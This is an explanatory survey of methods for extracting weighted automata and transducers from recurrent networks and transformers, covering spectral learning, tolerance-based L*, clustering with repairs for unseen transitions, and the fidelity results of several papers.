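A weighted automaton with two states can compute the number of *a*s minus the number of *b*s in a string of any length, which no DFA can do. The value of one state stays at 1, and the value of the other rises by 1 for each *a* and falls by 1 for each *b*. But if a network outputs 1 when this difference is 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, no weighted automaton can compute its output. For the prefixes *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on, and the suffixes *b*, *bb*, *bbb* and so on, the table has 1s on its diagonal and 0s everywhere else. No row is a weighted sum of the others, so the rank is infinite.

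Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, proved that no weighted automaton can describe the update of a saturated LSTM. Saturated networks are an idealised kind whose gates are always fully open or fully closed. The survey *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that the proof uses a function whose table has infinite rank. Saturated Elman networks and GRUs have finitely many hidden states, so weighted automata can describe them, though the automata may be very large. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Recurrences*, found several other recurrent designs whose updates are equivalent to weighted automata.

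### Spectral learning

Spectral learning builds a weighted automaton from part of the table of scores. These are the scores that the invented automaton gives:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by *a* | Followed by *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty string | 0.100 | 0.180 | 0.030 |
| *a* | 0.180 | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| *b* | 0.030 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

The third row is 0.3 times the first, but the second row is not a multiple of the first, so the rank is 2 and two states are enough. We use the first two rows as the states. The row for the prefix *ab* equals −0.04 times the first row plus 0.5 times the second, and these two numbers are the transition weights for reading *b* in the second state. The recovered automaton gives every string the same score as the original, but it has a negative weight, which we cannot interpret as a probability.

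A table of scores from a nonlinear network rarely has such a low rank. Spectral learning therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which splits the table $H$ into independent patterns in order of size, and keeps only the $r$ largest:

$$H \approx U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad A_x = \Sigma^{-1/2} V^\top H_x^\top U \Sigma^{-1/2}$$

Here $H_x$ is the same table with the character $x$ inserted between each prefix and suffix, and $r$ is the number of states. *Optimal Approximate Minimization of One-Letter Weighted Finite Automata* (2023) compares extraction from recurrent networks to shrinking an infinitely large automaton with as little error as possible.

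*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) uses spectral learning to extract weighted automata from recurrent networks trained on 48 synthetic datasets and 2 real ones, and reports that the automata approximated the networks very well. The method needs only the network's scores, so even a close match is evidence only that the automaton behaves like the network.

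### Learning with a tolerance

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts the L* algorithm to extract probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs) from networks that predict the next character. L* assigns two prefixes to the same state if their rows in its table are equal. A language model almost never gives exactly the same probabilities after two different prefixes, so the original L* would keep adding states forever.

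Weiss and colleagues therefore treat two rows as equal if their corresponding probabilities differ by no more than a tolerance $t$, usually 0.1. These are conditional probabilities, such as the probability of *u* after *q*. Whole-string probabilities would work poorly because they are close to 0 for all long strings, so their differences would fall within the tolerance regardless of the network.

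The tolerance makes it harder to group prefixes into states. If $t$ is 0.1, then 0.30 matches 0.38 and 0.38 matches 0.46, but 0.30 does not match 0.46. The algorithm starts with rough groups and splits them until every pair in a group matches and each character leads from a group to only one next group. Rounding the probabilities first would avoid this problem, but could separate two nearly equal values that fall on either side of a rounding boundary. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) analyses both kinds of comparison mathematically.

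Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples by sampling up to 500 strings and checking whether the two models' next-character probabilities differ by more than $t$. If the algorithm runs out of time, the unfinished automaton's probabilities are still within $t$ of the network's for every prefix in its table. However, small differences compound over a string. If the network gives each of ten characters a probability of 0.5 and the automaton gives each 0.4, the automaton's probability for the whole string is about a ninth of the network's.

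They tested the method on LSTMs trained on ten datasets from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol of a sequence. The datasets included artificial languages and data from natural language, software and biology. They also designed three small languages with unbounded history, in which the next-character probabilities can depend on characters any distance back. In the third, these probabilities depend on whether the numbers of 0s and 1s so far are odd or even. For comparison, they built n-gram models from strings generated by the same LSTMs, so these are also readouts of the networks. The table shows how often each readout's most likely next character differed from the LSTM's.

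| Training language | Characters in alphabet | PDFA | PDFA states | Spectral automaton | n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 8.4% | 4,988 | 5.3% | 9.6% |
| SPiCe 1 | 20 | 9.3% | 152 | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| SPiCe 2 | 10 | 8.0% | 962 | 26.3% | 27.8% |
| SPiCe 3 | 10 | 32.7% | 675 | 46.6% | 46.0% |
| SPiCe 4 | 33 | 30.1% | 4,999 | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 59.3% | 5,000 | 70.5% | 28.5% |
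| SPiCe 7 | 20 | 62.6% | 4,996 | 80.1% | 44.1% |
| SPiCe 9 | 11 | 50.3% | 4,992 | 30.3% | 12.3% |
| SPiCe 10 | 20 | 65.1% | 4,987 | 84.5% | 34.8% |
| SPiCe 14 | 27 | 44.2% | 4,999 | 53.1% | 7.9% |
| Unbounded history 1 | 2 | 0.0% | 9 | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Unbounded history 2 | 5 | 0.0% | 5 | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| Unbounded history 3 | 2 | 0.0% | 4 | 0.0% | 18.9% |

The PDFAs were the most faithful readouts on SPiCe 1 to 3, which are small artificial languages. They also had exactly the right states and transitions for the three languages with unbounded history, which no n-gram model can capture. ALERGIA, an older algorithm that learns from samples instead of queries, disagreed with the LSTMs trained on these three languages on at most 2.3% of predictions. But its automata had 25 to 56 states instead of 4 to 9, so it matched the LSTMs' predictions closely without finding the right structure.

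On the last six SPiCe datasets, the n-gram models were by far the most faithful. For SPiCe 14, an n-gram model using the last five characters matched the LSTM's most likely prediction 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a PDFA with 4,999 states. The comparison is somewhat uneven. The n-gram models were built from five million sampled strings, had up to 186,601 entries, and used whichever length scored best, while the PDFAs had reached their limit of 5,000 prefixes, nearly all of which became separate states. Still, the result suggests that these LSTMs' most likely predictions depend mainly on the last few characters, as Karpathy and colleagues also found for most of their network's improvement on *War and Peace*.

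The choice of tolerance can determine the result. With $t = 0.1$, the algorithm accepted a single-state automaton for SPiCe 1 because it passed the sampled test. This automaton always predicts the same character, and it disagreed with the LSTM's most likely prediction 37.6% of the time. Reducing the tolerance to 0.05 gave the 152-state automaton in the table. Probabilities over 20 characters are often small, so a difference of 0.1 can easily change which character is most likely.

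### Unseen transitions and lost context

Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022), in *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, returned to clustering because L* is too slow for a large vocabulary. They used two LSTMs that read whole words. One sorted news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy, and the other identified toxic comments with 90% accuracy. They clustered the label probabilities that each LSTM gave after every word, instead of its hidden states, using 40 clusters for the topics and 20 for toxicity. They then counted how often each word led from one cluster to another and used the frequencies as transition weights.

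They identified two sources of infidelity. The first is that most transitions never occur in the data. They estimated that about half of the 20,317 distinct words in the news titles (205,927 words in total) occur at most twice. The data therefore include transitions for such a word from at most two of the 40 states. If the unseen transitions have a weight of 0, a single rare word can reduce the score of the whole sentence to 0.

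Wei and colleagues filled these gaps with transitions from similar states. In their example, a word has never occurred in state 3. From state 1 it led once to state 1 and three times to state 2, and from state 2 it led once to state 1 and once to state 2. Counts from state 1 have double weight because state 1 is more similar to state 3 than state 2 is, so the combined counts are 3 for state 1 and 7 for state 2. Many words hardly change the network's output, so the automaton also has some probability of staying in its current state. If that probability is 0.5, the word leads from state 3 to state 1 with probability 0.15 and to state 2 with probability 0.35.

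The second source is lost context. The network may judge a comment equally harmless after "you are" and after "you are not", so clustering its outputs puts both in the same state, although "stupid" should then have different effects. To preserve some context, Wei and colleagues gave the automaton a fixed chance $s$ of staying in its current state after any word:

$$\hat{A}_x = sI + (1-s)A_x$$

With $s = 0.4$, the transition for the latest word has a weight of 0.6, the one before it 0.24, and the one before that 0.096. Finally, they ran the LSTMs on extra sentences with some words replaced by similar ones or by an unknown-word marker.

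The next table shows how often the automaton and the LSTM assigned the same label to test sentences. It also gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their label probabilities, which is 0 if the probabilities are identical. This second measure comes from *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

| Automaton | Same topic | Divergence | Same toxicity label | Divergence |
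|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen transitions set to 0 | 26% | 0.25 | 57% | 0.09 |
| Unseen transitions spread evenly over all states | 60% | 0.21 | 86% | 0.06 |
| Unseen transitions filled from similar states | 80% | 0.10 | 91% | 0.02 |
| Filled, with a fixed chance of staying | 82% | 0.13 | 92% | 0.03 |
| Filled, with a chance of staying and extra sentences | 84% | 0.12 | 94% | 0.02 |

Most of the improvement comes from filling the gaps. The repair for lost context raised agreement on labels by only one or two percentage points and made the probabilities less accurate. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the automaton's slower response to each word and call it a trade-off. The repair also cannot restore every lost distinction. For example, if "not" never changed the network's output, no earlier state of the automaton records it.

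The filled transitions are guesses about the network that could have been checked against it. For an unseen transition, a researcher could start the network from a few hidden states in the cluster, give it the word, and see which cluster it reaches. With 40 states and 20,317 words, there are 812,680 state-word pairs to check. A character-level network with 40 states and 27 characters would have only 1,080 pairs, so unseen transitions should be a much smaller problem.

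Wei and colleagues also found that increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 50 made the automata less faithful when unseen transitions were given a weight of 0 or had their weight spread evenly. More clusters usually helped in the Tomita experiments, where there are only two characters and every transition still has plenty of examples. With a vocabulary of thousands of words, adding clusters leaves even more transitions without examples.

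### Transducers in place of networks

In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) extract automata from character-level networks to use in place of the networks. A finite-state transducer is an automaton in which each transition reads one input symbol and writes zero or more output characters. Transducers run quickly on small devices such as phones, but an expert may need about 40 hours to write one by hand.

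They chose three tasks. In inflection, the input is a word with grammatical tags, such as *run* with tags for the third person singular present, and the output is *runs*. In pronunciation, the output is the word in phonetic symbols. In historical normalisation, the input is an old spelling, such as *thaire*, and the output is the modern spelling, *their*.

The input and output often differ in length, so an alignment program first assigns each output character to an input symbol. In *runs*, for example, the *n* of *run* can produce *ns*. Ginn and colleagues then train an Elman network to predict each piece of output from its hidden state and the next input symbol. They penalize weight matrices that stretch vectors a lot, which should help the hidden states settle near fixed points, like the states of an automaton.

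Next, they run the network on the training words and on invented inputs, such as known words with different tags, and cluster the hidden states with k-means. The invented inputs supply transitions that the training words lack. The transducer needs these because it gives no output if it reaches a symbol for which it has no transition.

Some clusters contain conflicts, where the same input symbol leads to different states or produces different outputs. If at least two of the alternatives are common enough, a classifier splits the cluster so that each part has only one of them. Splitting a cluster can create new conflicts in the clusters that lead to it, so the algorithm checks those again. It deletes alternatives that are too rare and finally minimises the transducer.

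Ginn and colleagues counted an output as correct only if every character was right. The table gives the unweighted averages of their results. OSTIA is an older algorithm that learns a transducer directly from pairs of inputs and outputs by merging states.

| Task | Languages | Extracted transducers | Range | OSTIA | Data-driven OSTIA | Other baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 22 | 76% | 38–99% | 16% | 17% | 90% (written by hand) |
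| Pronunciation | 15 | 33% | 6–60% | 6% | 9% | none |
| Normalisation | 7 | 51% | 21–80% | 44% | 43% | 37% (input unchanged) |

The inflection results leave out Sanskrit and Mezquital Otomi, which had the largest datasets of the 24 languages Ginn and colleagues list. Some test sets are also tiny. The extracted transducer for Tajik matched the handwritten one at 93.8%, which is 15 of 16 words. In normalisation, OSTIA did better on three of the seven languages.

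Pronunciation is difficult partly because the network reads from left to right. It must output a sound for the *c* in *cat* or *cent* before it receives the next letter. This limits both the network and the transducer, so the low scores do not show that extraction failed.

They report machine sizes only for Cebuano inflection, where the extracted transducer has 280 states and the handwritten one has 30. Both are 86.5% accurate. The extra states may reflect distinctions that the network makes, or they may come from clustering and splitting.

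Ginn and colleagues did not measure how often the transducers agreed with their source networks or report the networks' accuracy. Several of their choices favour accuracy over fidelity. They gave the transducer the correct outputs for the training words, even where the network was wrong. They deleted rare transitions and chose the number of clusters by how well the transducer performed on validation data. These choices are sensible for building a tool, but they can remove the network's mistakes from the extracted transducer.

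There is some evidence that the transducers learned useful behaviour from the networks. On the invented inputs, the transducer was trained on the network's predictions. Without these inputs, accuracy fell by 2 to 8 percentage points on the three inflection and pronunciation datasets tested, though it rose slightly on Swedish normalisation. This does not establish the paper's broader conclusion that the results confirm a theoretical claim that the hidden states of recurrent networks behave like those of finite automata. The networks had been trained with a penalty meant to encourage such behaviour, and the study did not test whether the transducers' states matched it. A simple first test would be to compare the transducer's outputs with the network's on held-out words, especially words that the network gets wrong.

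### From a transformer to a weighted automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose extracting a weighted automaton from a transformer with a single attention layer. Attention computes a weighted average over the characters so far, and a recurrent network can compute the same average by updating it one character at a time. They then apply spectral learning to the recurrent network. As printed, this network divides by the total weight twice, but omitting the second division corrects the error.

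The weights in the average depend on the latest character, so the recurrent network would need that character before it processes the sequence. The construction assumes the character is given. With a finite alphabet, the network could instead keep a separate average for each possible latest character and use the matching one at the end.

For strings up to a chosen length $\theta$, the automaton's score differs from the recurrent network's by at most

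$$C(\theta, k, r) \cdot \eta$$

Here $k$ is the size of the alphabet, $r$ is the number of states, and $\eta$ measures the part of the score table that spectral learning discards. The factor $C$ grows polynomially with all three. The bound is theoretical, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the method on a real transformer, so they report no measured error. They also do not estimate $\eta$. Their table needs a row and a column for every string of up to $\theta$ characters. With a 27-character alphabet and $\theta = 5$, it would have about 15 million rows and 15 million columns.
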